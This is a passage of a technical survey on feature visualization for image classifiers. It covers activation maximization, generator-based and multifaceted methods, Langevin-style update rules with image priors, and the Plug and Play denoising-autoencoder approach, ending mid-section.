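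The blank picture's density exceeds that of a typical sample by a factor with more than 32,000 digits. Sampling still never produces anything like it, because far more images have a length near 388 than near 0. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it because far more sequences have about 600 heads.

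Photographs are not independent random numbers, so this might not matter for them. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg looked for the images with the highest probability density under several diffusion models. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps, and the usual sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step. Karczewski and colleagues ran this sampler up to a chosen point, then stopped adding noise and followed only the deterministic part of each step.

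If the data follow a normal distribution, this procedure leads almost exactly to the highest-density image that could come from the half-finished one. For photographs it is an approximation, but it still finds images with much higher density than ordinary sampling does. In CIFAR-10 tests at several noise levels, none of the 512 ordinary samples started from each half-finished image had a higher density than the procedure's result from that same image.

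Images that the model gave higher density looked worse. When Karczewski and colleagues switched the noise off early, they got blank pictures. Switching it off somewhat later produced cartoon drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons, and switching it off near the end produced blurry photographs. They also found that blurring real photographs of faces always raised the density the model gave them, and that more blur raised it further. The density had a 97 percent correlation with how little information a picture contained, as measured by its compressed file size. However, six sevenths of the 1,344 pictures in that comparison were deliberately blurred, so the correlation is weak evidence about differences between ordinary sharp photographs.

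Even with a good image prior, the maximum of the joint model may not be a good picture. A search that reached the maximum might return a cartoon or a blur, and it would return the same image every time. Ordinary photographs have details that no single peak contains, and a sampler's noise adds such details.

### Realistic pictures of the same flower

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) made the images much more realistic but not much more varied. Its method, usually called DGN-AM (activation maximization with a deep generator network), generates the image with a second network instead of changing pixels directly.

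Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had already trained the generator to reconstruct a photograph from a code, which consists of the 4,096 activations the photograph produces at CaffeNet's fc6 layer. This is the first of three layers near the output in which every unit receives input from all the units in the layer below. They trained the generator to make its image match the original pixel by pixel, produce similar activations at an earlier layer of CaffeNet, and fool a discriminator, as in a GAN.

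Write y for the code, G(y) for the image that the generator draws from it, and a for the activation of the unit under study. The search looks for the code that maximizes

a(G(y)) − λ‖y‖

Here ‖y‖ is the length of the code and λ is a small weight, which Nguyen and colleagues set to 0.005. Each step of the search has four parts:

1. The generator draws an image from the current code.
2. The classifier processes the image, which gives the unit's activation.
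3. Backpropagation carries the gradient from the unit back through the classifier, the image and the generator to the code.
4. Each number in the code moves slightly in the direction that raises the objective, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.

Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code between zero and an upper limit that they calculated from the codes of real photographs. This restriction made the images much better.

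A generator trained to reconstruct photographs is unlikely to produce noise. For CaffeNet's classes, the method produced table lamps, lipsticks and small birds with natural colours and coherent shapes. Generators trained on codes from earlier, convolutional layers worked less well and tended to repeat fragments of an object. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in those codes affects only a small area of the image, so nothing guides how the search arranges the parts into a whole object. They also compared the results with the closest training photographs, both by pixels and by activations in each layer, and found no sign of copying.

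They chose the penalty strength, number of steps and step size by looking for the best pictures. Across their experiments, they found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable it was. This suggests that the quality came mostly from the generator and the settings, and that increasing the activation further would not have improved the images.

The follow-up work on Plug and Play networks showed how little the generated images varied. Nguyen and colleagues ran DGN-AM repeatedly for several classes, including "cardoon", a thistle-like relative of the artichoke. The cardoon runs kept producing a close-up of a single plant against a green background, with slight changes in the angle or the number of flowers but the same composition. Random cardoon photographs from the training set were much more diverse. The generated images closely resembled the nine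 training photographs that most activated the cardoon unit, and they varied about as little as those nine.

The two-kind model shows how the nine strongest photographs can misrepresent a class. If class A has 1,300 images, about as many as an ImageNet class, then about 130 of them are of the rare kind. The odds of A are less than seven to one at +1 and 6.6 million to one at +5, so the nine images with the highest class probability would almost always be of the rare kind. Someone who saw only those nine couldn't tell that nine tenths of the class looked different. L2 decay pushed the search towards the common kind instead, so the kind that a collapsed search shows depends on the constraints and need not be the most common one.

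The repeated cardoons seem unlikely to be the GAN failure, even though a discriminator helped to train the generator. The generator was also trained to redraw every training photograph from its code, which penalized it for dropping the unusual ones. Nguyen and colleagues later got more varied cardoons by adding a learned prior over codes to the search. The penalty on the length of the code can't be the whole explanation either. When they removed it for one comparison and added a negligible amount of noise, they got qualitatively the same result, with the image staying the same even after many steps.

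### One unit, several facets

DGN-AM also produced some odd compositions, such as a school bus off to one side and dogs that were often just patches of fur. Nguyen and colleagues wondered whether the method was at fault or these units had no standard view to show. In the supplement to *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, they counted the training photographs that showed the standard view of an object, such as a whole bus or a terrier standing on four legs.

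| Class | Photographs with the standard view | Does DGN-AM usually show it? |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | No |
| Tabby cat | 3% | No |
| Irish terrier | 4% | No |
| Hartebeest | 6% | No |
| Cup | 18% | No |
| Joystick | 19% | Yes |
| Lipstick | 29% | Yes |
| Table lamp | 31% | Yes |
| Beacon | 39% | Yes |
| Brambling | 49% | Yes |

They then split each of the first five classes in two, putting the standard views in a separate class, and trained a new network on the resulting 1,005 classes. For the new classes, DGN-AM drew whole buses with wheels and windows, and standing terriers, so the generator could already draw these views. When the standard view is a small minority of a class, the search for that class apparently ends in a different view. But cups and joysticks have almost the same share of standard views, so the share alone cannot explain the difference.

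The distinct kinds of image to which one unit responds are its facets. Earlier in 2016, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, had tried to show each facet separately. ImageNet's class "grocery store", for instance, includes shelves of fruit, cashiers at work and shop fronts seen from the car park. They suspected that an ordinary search assembles different facets in different parts of the picture, which gives mixed-up colours and fragments that don't fit together. Their remedy was to choose the starting images more carefully:

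1. Run all of a class's roughly 1,300 training photographs through the classifier and record the 4,096 activations of each at fc7, the layer after fc6.
2. Reduce these numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs differ most. Then place the photographs on a flat map with t-SNE, a method that keeps similar items close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
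4. Average the 15 photographs nearest to the centre of each cluster.
5. Start activation maximization from each of the ten blurry averages, with constraints that suppress fine noise.

For "bell pepper" this produced red, green and yellow peppers, alone and in groups. For "movie theater" it produced rows of seats and the building's front by day and by night, and for "bow tie" it produced ties on people and cats. The method also works on units inside the network, starting from the 1,000 photographs or patches that excite each unit most. Nguyen and colleagues saw no noticeable facets in the first two layers, but from the third layer up the facets became increasingly different. One fc6 unit responded to turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, so it may detect things underwater.

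This method runs ascent from several chosen starting points, like the runs on the two hills of the toy model. It produces one picture per cluster, whether the cluster contains ten photographs or five hundred, so it can show that a facet exists but not how common it is. It also needs a collection of photographs and can start only from the kinds of image in it, so it loses one advantage of synthesis.

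Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge several other problems. They set the number of clusters by hand and had no way to find the true number of facets. They also weren't sure why the averages helped. An average may supply only a rough layout of colours, or it may contain faint copies of the original photographs, which the search then recovers. Starting from different images also didn't always produce different results. For one unit inside the network, the search turned both a white photocopier and a truck into a yellow dog.

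Searches that started from photographs of stuffed or sliced peppers also tended to end in images of whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues offer three explanations. The different peppers share their colour and shiny skin, so the starting image may steer the search too weakly. The network may never have learned to connect stuffing with peppers. Whole peppers may also be so common in the training data that far more starting points lead to them and the gradients towards them are steeper. Under the second explanation, stuffed peppers would be missing because of a gap in what the classifier learned, while under the third they would be missing because the search favours whole peppers, given what the classifier learned. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

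### Other ways to force variety

A year earlier, in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) had changed the path of the gradient instead of the starting image. They switched off a random half of the units in the fully connected layers, as in the training technique dropout, and ran the search through the remaining half. Different halves gave different poses, species, layouts or sizes of the same object. When they tried two halves with two random starts each, the choice of units affected the style more than the start did. With all the units on, the search tends to produce a composite, with parts in several styles all over the picture.

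This is good evidence that one class output draws on several facets. But each picture shows what excites half of the network, not the full network that people use. Wei and colleagues also chose units more deliberately, by grouping the training images by their fc7 activations and keeping on the units that belonged to one group. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues credit this work as the first such method they knew of, but note that it showed only two facets per output and had no systematic way to find them all.

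Another way, used in DGN-AM, is to excite two units at once. Maximizing the sum of their activations often fails because one unit is easier to excite and dominates the image, so Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on the difference between the two activations. Many of the resulting images showed things that don't exist, such as a small bird with the horns of a gazelle. Others showed facets that the ordinary search had missed. Combining "American lobster" with "candle" produced an image of people eating lobster from a plate, and combining "prison" with "candle" produced a prison at night. The method still requires a person to think of a suitable second unit.

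In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe a more direct approach. They optimize several images together and reward them for being different. For each image, they build a table, known as a Gram matrix, that records how strongly each pair of filters in a layer responds at the same places:

G_ij = Σ_(u,v) f_i(u,v) f_j(u,v)

Here f_i(u,v) is the response of filter i at position (u,v). The sum runs over all positions, so changing an object's texture changes the table, but moving the object to another corner hardly does. The diversity term is the negative cosine similarity between two images' tables, summed over all pairs of images. The search maximizes this term along with the activation.

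For one unit in GoogLeNet, the ordinary search produced an image that looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes and with differently curved edges, which suggested that the unit mainly detects fur. Photographs that strongly activated the unit broadly confirmed this, although one showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Another unit turned out to respond to several kinds of ball.

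The reward for difference doesn't require the differences to be natural. In the toy model with L2 decay, a weak reward would move two images to either side of 1.36, and neither would reach the rare kind at +5. Olah and colleagues report that in real networks, irrelevant details such as eyes can appear just because they make the images differ, and the balls don't separate neatly into footballs, golf balls and tennis balls. Methods that start from clusters of photographs divide the facets more naturally, but may be less useful for understanding how the network behaves on other data.

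One GoogLeNet unit responded to cat and fox faces and also to car bodies. No single picture could represent that unit well, however natural it looked. Olah and colleagues take such cases as a sign that individual units may be the wrong parts of a network to visualize.

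## The joint model p(x)p(y|x) and the update rule it gives

Plain activation maximization follows only the class gradient, so nothing keeps the image close to a photograph. It also adds no noise, so each run settles on a peak. In the Plug and Play paper, Nguyen and colleagues treat the search as an attempt to sample from the joint model p(x,y) = p(x)p(y|x). From this they derive one update rule that includes both noise and a term that keeps the image realistic.

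### A product of two experts

Nguyen and colleagues describe the joint model as a product of experts, Geoffrey Hinton's name for a model that multiplies several probabilities together. The experts here are the classifier probability and the image prior, and if either is very low, so is the product. In the one-pixel model, the classifier gives class A a probability of almost exactly 1 at x = 10, but p(x) there is about 5×10⁻¹⁹. The product is therefore also about 5×10⁻¹⁹, compared with 0.20 at x = 1.

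Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives what physicists call an energy, which is low for probable states:

E(x,y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The energy is 1.6 at x = 1 and 42 at x = 10. Each further condition on the image adds a term. The name "plug and play" means that a researcher can replace either the classifier or the prior without changing the other.

Nguyen and colleagues choose the class before the search and keep it fixed. They could have let the label change during sampling too, but labels do not change gradually. Between the images of two classes there is usually a wide region of very improbable images, and a sampler that moves in small steps would rarely cross it. With the class fixed, p(x|y) is proportional to p(x)p(y|x), so the gradients of the two logarithms simply add:

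∇log p(x|y) = ∇log p(x) + ∇log p(y|x)

To make an image more typical of its class, we move it along the sum of two directions, one towards typical images in general and one that raises the class probability.

### From sampling to the three-term rule

To get samples, Nguyen and colleagues start from a standard procedure, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm:

1. Add a little random noise to the current image to get a candidate.
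2. Divide the candidate's density by the current image's density.
3. If the ratio is at least 1, move to the candidate. If it is 0.3, say, move with a probability of 30 percent and otherwise stay.

After enough steps, the images visited are samples from the density. But this method explores such a high-dimensional space slowly, because almost any random change to a photograph makes it less natural. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm proposes better candidates by adding both noise of variance σ² and a step of size σ²/2 along the gradient of the log density. It keeps the accept-or-reject test, with a slightly more complicated ratio.

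The test requires the value of p(x), or at least ratios of such values, and for most models of images nobody can compute these. The gradient is often easier to get. The ratio also approaches 1 as the steps shrink, so with small steps the test would accept nearly every candidate. Nguyen and colleagues therefore leave it out, as an earlier method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics had done, and accept everything:

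x ← x + (σ²/2) ∇log p(x|y) + N(0, σ²)

Here N(0, σ²) stands for a fresh random number for every pixel, with mean 0 and variance σ². Splitting the gradient into its two parts and giving each part its own weight leads to the rule that the rest of their paper builds on:

x ← x + ε1 ∇log p(x) + ε2 ∇log p(y|x) + N(0, ε3²)

- The ε1 term moves the image towards a more ordinary image, of whatever class.
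- The ε2 term moves it towards an image with a higher probability for the chosen class.
- The ε3 term moves it at random, so that it does not settle on one peak.

(In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues swap the names ε1 and ε2.)

### The one-pixel model with its prior

In the one-pixel model, both gradients have simple formulas. The image prior is the average of two bell curves, centred on +1 and −1. Multiplying out the exponents gives

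p(x) ∝ e^(−x²/2) (e^x + e^(−x))

The logarithm of this is −x²/2 + log(e^x + e^(−x)), and its gradient is −x + tanh x, where tanh x = (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)). The class gradient, 2/(1 + e^(2x)), is the same as 1 − tanh x. With equal weights, the tanh terms cancel:

(−x + tanh x) + (1 − tanh x) = 1 − x

| x | Prior gradient | Class gradient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.238 | 1.762 | 2 |
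| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.238 | 0.238 | 0 |
| 3 | −2.005 | 0.005 | −2 |
| 10 | −9.000 | 4×10⁻⁹ | −9 |

At x = 1, the most typical image of class A, the two gradients are now equal and opposite, so ascent stops there instead of continuing past it as the unregularized search did. From x = 10, where the class gradient has practically vanished, the prior brings the image back. The prior alone would lead to x = 0, an image midway between the classes, which is the two-class version of "an ordinary image of whatever class".

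With noise, the rule produces samples. If ε1 = ε2 = ε and ε3² = 2ε, as Langevin sampling requires, each step multiplies the distance from 1 by 1 − ε and adds noise of variance 2ε. In the long run the images follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1/(1 − ε/2). The true variance is 1, but the rule gives 1.005 for ε = 0.01 and 1.33 for ε = 0.5. The excess arises because the rule omits the accept-or-reject test.

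About 16 percent of these samples lie below x = 0, where the classifier gives class B the higher probability. This matches the real images of class A, 16 percent of which also lie there. Sampling from p(x|A) shows what class A looks like, including the images that the classifier gets wrong, whereas activation maximization never ends on such an image.

Noise cannot replace the prior. If x can range from −10 to 10 and the sampler uses only the class gradient and matching noise, about 70 percent of its samples lie beyond x = 3, compared with only 2 percent of class A images.

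### Which class gradient belongs in the rule

The derivation requires the gradient of log p(y|x). Most earlier searches used the gradient of the logit, and some tried the gradient of the probability. We write z_j for the logit of class j and p_j for its softmax probability.

| Quantity to increase | Gradient |
|---|---|
| Logit, z_y | ∂z_y/∂x |
| Probability, p_y | p_y (∂z_y/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂z_j/∂x) |
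| Log probability, log p_y | ∂z_y/∂x − Σ_j p_j ∂z_j/∂x |

The gradients of log p(y|x) and p(y|x) differ only by the factor p_y. With 1,000 classes, a random starting image may give the chosen class a probability of a thousandth or much less, and the gradient of the probability shrinks in proportion. At x = −5 in the one-pixel model, the gradient of log p(A|x) is 2.00 and that of p(A|x) is 0.00009. Simonyan and colleagues had avoided the probability because a search can raise it by lowering the other logits. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this small factor, not the other logits, spoiled the pictures. They found that the log probability, which also contains the other logits, worked well.

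If a sampler adds the gradient of p(y|x), rather than log p(y|x), to that of log p(x), it draws from a density proportional to p(x)·e^(p(y|x)). Since p(y|x) lies between 0 and 1, the class can change an image's density by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. This does little harm with one pixel, where ascent with the true prior ends at 0.97 instead of 1. But the densities of photographs can differ by factors with thousands of digits, so the class would have almost no influence on which photographs the sampler draws.

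The trouble with the logit is that the class probabilities do not determine it. The one-pixel classifier can have the logits x and −x, or 2x and 0, or 0 and −2x, and its probabilities are the same in each case. Ascent on the logit of class A plus the log of the true prior ends at 1.96 with the first pair, at about 3 with the second and at 0 with the third. Ascent on the log probability ends at 1 with all of them. The cross-entropy loss depends only on differences between logits, so it leaves open which of these versions training produces. (Some later work gives the logit a meaning of its own by reading it as a log joint density.)

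However, Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2018) note in *Diagnostic Visualization for Deep Neural Networks Using Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* that a search on the softmax output favours patches unique to the class and may remove features that the class shares with others. For example, hartebeests and impalas both have four legs, so legs do little to distinguish them. This does not matter in a joint model with a good prior, because the prior assigns low probability to images of animals without legs. With a weak prior, nothing restores the legs, which may partly explain why the logit worked so well in earlier methods.

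### What separate weights do to the target

Langevin sampling requires ε1 = ε2 = ε3²/2. Nguyen and colleagues found that separate weights worked better in practice, and they suggest that tuning them may compensate for the missing accept-or-reject test. They describe changing the balance between gradient and noise as changing the temperature. They do not give the density that the rule targets when all three weights differ. The following calculation, which is not theirs, uses only the definitions above.

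A Langevin sampler with noise of variance ε3² draws from a density q if its gradient step equals (ε3²/2)∇log q(x). The gradient step in the rule is ε1∇log p(x) + ε2∇log p(y|x). Setting the two equal and solving for q gives

log q(x) = (2/ε3²) [ε1 log p(x) + ε2 log p(y|x)] + constant

q(x) ∝ [p(x)^ε1 · p(y|x)^ε2]^(2/ε3²)

This holds for small steps, and the sampled distribution equals p(x|y) only if ε1 = ε2 = ε3²/2. With any other values, it differs from p(x|y) in one or both of two ways.

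If ε1 and ε2 are equal but the noise is too weak, q is p(x|y) raised to a power above 1. This sharpens the peaks and makes rare kinds of image rarer. In the class with two kinds of image, where nine tenths lie around +1 and one tenth around +5, a power of 2 cuts the share of the rare kind from 10 percent to a little over 1 percent. As the noise goes to zero, the power grows without limit, only the peaks remain, and the sampler becomes ordinary gradient ascent. So a sampler with too little noise can cover the facets of a class in the wrong proportions, even with a perfect prior.

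If ε2 is larger than ε1, the target counts the classifier's evidence more than once. With ε2 = 10·ε1, it is as though the product contained ten copies of the classifier and one of the prior. The peak of q then moves away from the typical image of the class, to the side where the classifier is more certain:

| ε2/ε1 | Peak of q | Classifier probability there | Density of class A there, relative to its maximum |
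|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 90% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.65 | 0.96 | 81% |
| 100 | 2.45 | 0.99 | 35% |

A hundredfold imbalance moves the result only 1.45 standard deviations here, because the class gradient fades quickly. In a real classifier, the gradient may persist much longer for some patterns. Nguyen and colleagues used weights much further apart than these in their experiments with learned priors.

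Jiang and colleagues state their target openly. They sample images from

P(x) ∝ exp( (a(x) + Σ_i λ_i R_i(x)) / T )

where a(x) is the activation of the unit, each R_i is a regularizer with weight λ_i, and T is the temperature. The user can change the weights and the temperature while the sampler runs. Raising the temperature gives noisy images, which settle into different natural-looking ones once the temperature comes down again. The formula describes their samples only roughly, because their algorithm also rescales some of the gradients and adds momentum. But it treats the balance between the unit and the prior as a choice that the user makes, and it claims no single correct picture.

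Unequal weights are fine for someone who only wants attractive pictures, but they matter for claims about the classifier. How typical and varied the pictures are, and how often each facet appears, all depend on the three weights. Pictures made with unequal weights represent neither p(x|y) nor the classifier alone.

### Older methods as image priors

The rule also lets us compare earlier methods, which mostly amount to particular settings of (ε1, ε2, ε3) and choices of p(x). Unconstrained ascent is (0, 1, 0). Nguyen and colleagues point out that it also corresponds to giving positive weight to a prior that is the same for every image, since the gradient of a constant is zero. Leaving out the prior therefore makes the poor assumption that television static is as probable as a photograph.

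L2 decay is (λ, 1, 0) with a Gaussian prior. Subtract the average photograph from every image, so that the average lies at zero, and let

p(x) ∝ e^(−‖x‖²/(2s²))

The gradient of log p(x) is −x/s². Writing λ for the prior's weight divided by s², the rule without noise becomes

x ← (1 − λ)x + ∇log p(y|x)

which is the familiar decay step. The penalty λ‖x‖² that Simonyan and colleagues subtracted from the logit is the same prior in another form.

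Without a prior, the search in the one-pixel model goes to infinity. A decay of 0.1 ends it at 1.32. A decay of 0.5, which corresponds to a Gaussian with the true prior's mean of 0 and variance of 2, ends it at 0.74. Both results are far better than having no prior. With many pixels, however, such a Gaussian limits how extreme the pixel values are but not how they are arranged. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves ‖x‖ unchanged, so the prior gives the shuffled image the same density as the original.

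Jiang and colleagues found that with L2 decay, the final picture is proportional to the unit's own gradient. A search that maximizes a(x) − (λ/2)‖x‖² stops where ∇a(x) = λx, so each pixel shows how strongly a small change there would affect the unit. They value this property because other regularizers distort the relationship between the picture and the gradient. However, the picture also has all the fine-grained unevenness of the gradient.

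In an appendix to their 2014 work on fooling images, Nguyen and colleagues used decay, blurred the image slightly after each gradient step, and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. They noticed that lowering the step size of the class gradient made the regularization much stronger, because decay and blurring continued at full strength. This is equivalent to reducing ε2 in the update rule while keeping ε1 the same. In the one-pixel model with a decay of 0.1, the search ends at 1.32 with a class step of 1 and at 0.52 with a class step of 0.1.

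Blurring also corresponds to a prior. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. A Gaussian blur multiplies the strength of each wave by a factor k, which is 1 for uniform brightness and falls towards 0 for the finest stripes. Each blurring step therefore removes a fraction 1 − k of the wave, which is the gradient step for a Gaussian prior in which the wave's strength has a variance proportional to 1/(1 − k). This prior makes fine stripes improbable and leaves overall brightness unconstrained. L2 decay is the special case in which k is 1 − λ for every wave.

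Total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, gives a prior p(x) ∝ e^(−λTV(x)). With absolute differences, a sudden edge is penalized no more than a gradual change of the same total size. With squared differences, sudden edges are penalized more heavily, which makes the pictures smoother. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, used a family of such penalties, along with one on large pixel values, to approximate a prior on natural images. They argued that classifiers are essentially "unspecified" outside the natural images they were trained on, so a visualization should stay among those images. A single constant in their method balances the network against the prior, as ε2/ε1 does. In their work on facets, Nguyen and colleagues got fairly good pictures using total variation alone as the prior, running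 100 steps to reduce it for every step that increased the activation.

Jitter is harder to place. The search shifts the image by a few pixels at random before each step, which gave Mahendran and Vedaldi larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" output. Nguyen and colleagues group jitter with the priors but note that it has no explicit formula for p(x). Instead, they write it as a general operation r that acts on the image:

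x ← r(x) + ∇log p(y|x)

Jitter can also be read as changing the classifier p(y|x) rather than the prior p(x). On average, a search with random shifts climbs the mean of log p(y|x) over all shifted copies of the image. This in effect replaces the classifier with a version that responds less to patterns in one exact position, so the resulting pictures describe a slightly different classifier from the one under study.

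Nguyen and colleagues conclude in the 2019 survey that priors on smoothness, pixel values and colour effectively match only the local statistics of photographs. The scattered pieces of pepper can satisfy all of these priors.

### Priors measured from photographs

More recent hand-designed priors use values measured from photographs. In 2023, Fel, Boissin and colleagues examined why a popular method by Olah and colleagues fails on large modern networks (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*). That method represents the image as a sum of waves and boosts the low-frequency ones. For a vision transformer, its pictures still contained far more fine detail than ImageNet photographs do. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess in older networks such as VGG.

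The MACO method separates each wave into its magnitude (its strength) and its phase (where its crests lie). People recognize objects mainly from the phases. MACO fixes each magnitude at its average over ImageNet, so gradient ascent adjusts only the phases. At each step, MACO also adds a little noise and crops the image at random, to about a quarter of its size on average.

As a prior, this makes all images with exactly the average magnitudes equally probable and all others impossible. It excludes nearly every real photograph, but it allows the image from which the search starts, which has completely random phases and looks more like smoke than like any object. MACO thus fixes the amount of fine detail, while the classifier determines how the picture is arranged.

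Fel and colleagues compared 500 pictures per method for three networks. FID measures the distance between two sets of images using a network's features, and a lower value means the sets are more similar. Transfer is the range of accuracies six other classifiers had in assigning the pictures to the intended class.

| Network | FID, MACO | FID, Olah's method | Transfer, MACO | Transfer, Olah's method |
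|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 231 | 250 | 64–96% | 25–61% |
| ViT | 242 | 258 | 48–84% | 25–62% |
| ResNetV2 | 313 | 318 | 82–97% | 20–64% |

The pictures transfer much better, but by FID they are only 2 to 8 percent closer to photographs. Fel and colleagues also asked 174 people which of two copies of a photograph, with different parts covered, would activate a unit more. They did significantly better with MACO's pictures for that unit than with those from Olah's method, which gave no significant advantage over seeing no pictures.

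One test of MACO shows a trade-off between the two experts. Removing its transparency mask (which hides unimportant regions), random crops and added noise raised the average logit from 5.1 to 11.7 but also raised the FID from 211 to 325. The images with the highest logits were the least natural, as we would expect from the joint model.

Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, measure the prior from activations inside the network. They run randomly chosen photographs of a class through the classifier and record the activations of every channel in a few layers (a channel is the set of units that apply the same weights at different positions). They then adjust a new image until its activations have the same distribution. They sort both sets of values and match them by rank, so the position with the highest activation in the new image gets the highest reference value as its target, the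 next gets the next highest, and so on. The loss is the mean squared difference from these targets, plus small penalties on total variation and on the L2 norm.

This discourages the repetition seen in fooling images. If photographs of foxes excite an ear channel at two positions, a picture with a dozen pairs of ears produces more high values than the photographs do. For units inside the network, the references are the image patches that excite the unit most. Görgün and colleagues weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit. Without this weighting, the picture for a beak unit would also include the grass behind most of the birds.

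They measured how often the studied network and CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, each assigned the pictures to the right class.

| Network | Own accuracy, MACO | Own accuracy, VITAL | CLIP, MACO | CLIP, VITAL | CLIP, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29% | 99.9% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 99.97% | 7% | 64% | 66% |
| DenseNet121 | 9% | 99.9% | 9% | 59% | 71% |
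| ViT-L-16 | 44% | 99.8% | 4% | 68% | 65% |
| ViT-L-32 | 25% | 90% | 18% | 56% | 66% |

The CLIP figures are the stronger evidence, because VITAL did not use CLIP to make the pictures. DeepInversion, an older method that combines the logit with feature statistics, had a lower FID than VITAL on both ResNet50 and DenseNet121. It also reached 100 percent accuracy on both networks, but CLIP recognized only 30 percent of its pictures for ResNet50 and 10 percent for DenseNet121.

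Part of VITAL's lead over MACO may come from how each team ran MACO. Fel and colleagues reported that other classifiers recognized at least 82 percent of the pictures MACO made for ResNetV2. In the tests by Görgün and colleagues, ResNet50 recognized only 29 percent of the pictures MACO made for ResNet50 itself. The two teams used different networks and probably different settings.

In a study with 58 people, VITAL's pictures of classes and of inner units received about ten times as many high ratings as the other methods' pictures. The ratings for inner units are somewhat biased towards VITAL, because participants compared each picture with the kind of image patches that VITAL's pictures are optimized to match. VITAL's pictures also did best in a harder task without this bias, in which participants described a picture without knowing its class. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that complex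 spatial arrangements remain difficult. Sorting the activations discards their positions, so the main loss does little to put the parts of an object in the right places.

VITAL also does not keep the joint model's separation between p(x) and p(y|x). Its loss contains no class probability or logit. The reference photographs specify the class, so the method approximates p(x|y) directly, using the classifier's features to measure similarity. If every photograph of a class shows the same background, the generated image may show it too, even if the class output doesn't depend on it. Studying a new class also requires photographs of that class, whereas p(x)p(y|x) requires only the classifier and a general image prior.

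## Learning the prior: the Plug and Play experiments

Hand-designed priors capture the local statistics of photographs but hardly constrain what a photograph shows. In the Plug and Play experiments of 2016, Nguyen and colleagues replaced these priors with one that a network learns from photographs. The update rule uses only the score of p(x), ∇log p(x), which a network trained to remove noise from images can estimate. All their results come from AlexNet, so they may not hold for today's classifiers.

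### How denoising gives the score

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a code and reconstructs the input from that code. A denoising autoencoder gets a noisy image as input and has to return the clean original. Write R(x) for its output and σ for the standard deviation of the added noise. Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved that with Gaussian noise, squared error and unlimited capacity and data, the best possible autoencoder satisfies

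∇log p(x) ≈ (R(x) − x)/σ²

The approximation means that the change the network makes to an image points towards more probable images. It becomes exact as σ goes to zero.

The reason is short. Many clean images x′ could lie behind a noisy image x, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is:

R(x) = ∫ x′ p(x′) N(x; x′, σ²) dx′ / p_σ(x)

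Here N(x; x′, σ²) is the bell curve of the noise around x′, and p_σ(x) = ∫ p(x′) N(x; x′, σ²) dx′ is the density of noisy images, a blurred version of p(x). The gradient of the bell curve with respect to x is the bell curve times (x′ − x)/σ². Putting this into the integral for p_σ and dividing by p_σ(x) gives

∇log p_σ(x) = (R(x) − x)/σ²

This holds exactly for any amount of noise, but it is the score of the blurred density. In the one-pixel model, the true score at x = 3 is −2.005. An ideal denoiser gives these estimates:

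| Noise σ | R(3) | (R(3) − 3)/σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.980 | −1.985 |
| 0.5 | 2.597 | −1.613 |
| 1 | 1.953 | −1.047 |

The direction is right every time, but with more noise the pull weakens and fine structure in the density disappears. With too little noise, as Alain and Bengio point out, the network is never trained on inputs far from the data and may behave strangely there. In one of their examples, a badly trained autoencoder moved points towards regions with no data.

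The useful information is in the direction of R(x) − x. A good reconstruction, where this difference is small, does not prove that an image is probable. *Representation Learning* (2012) notes that the score is zero at the minima of a density as well as at its maxima. In the class with two kinds of image, a denoiser trained with little noise would return an image at the minimum between them almost unchanged, although images are more common on both sides.

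### From pixels to codes

The simplest variant, PPGN-x, searches over pixels. (PPGN stands for Plug and Play Generative Network.) Nguyen and colleagues trained a small convolutional autoencoder on unlabelled ImageNet images, with noise of 25.6 brightness levels, and put its output into the update rule:

x ← x + ε1 (R(x) − x) + ε2 ∇log p(y|x) + N(0, ε3²)

The constant σ² is now part of ε1. Here ε1 = 1, so each step replaces the image with its denoised version, then adds the class gradient and fresh noise. Over hundreds of steps, the images grew blurrier and changed only slightly. Nguyen and colleagues had expected both problems, and they attribute the blur to a poor model of the data. The training target probably also contributed, because the average of the many sharp images that could have produced a noisy one is blurred.

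To speed up the movement, they switched to searching over codes. Earlier work had found that samplers explore faster in the higher layers of a network. This makes sense for photographs. Turning one picture of a planetarium into another, pixel by pixel, means passing through blends that look like neither, whereas a generator can draw something coherent from codes in between. They reused DGN-AM's generator G, which draws images from fc6 codes. Writing h for the code, the rule becomes

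h ← h + ε1 (R(h) − h) + ε2 ∇log p(y|G(h)) + N(0, ε3²)

The class gradient reaches the code as it did in DGN-AM, but the prior now has two parts. The generator limits which images the search can produce, and the term R(h) − h pulls the code towards the codes of real photographs.

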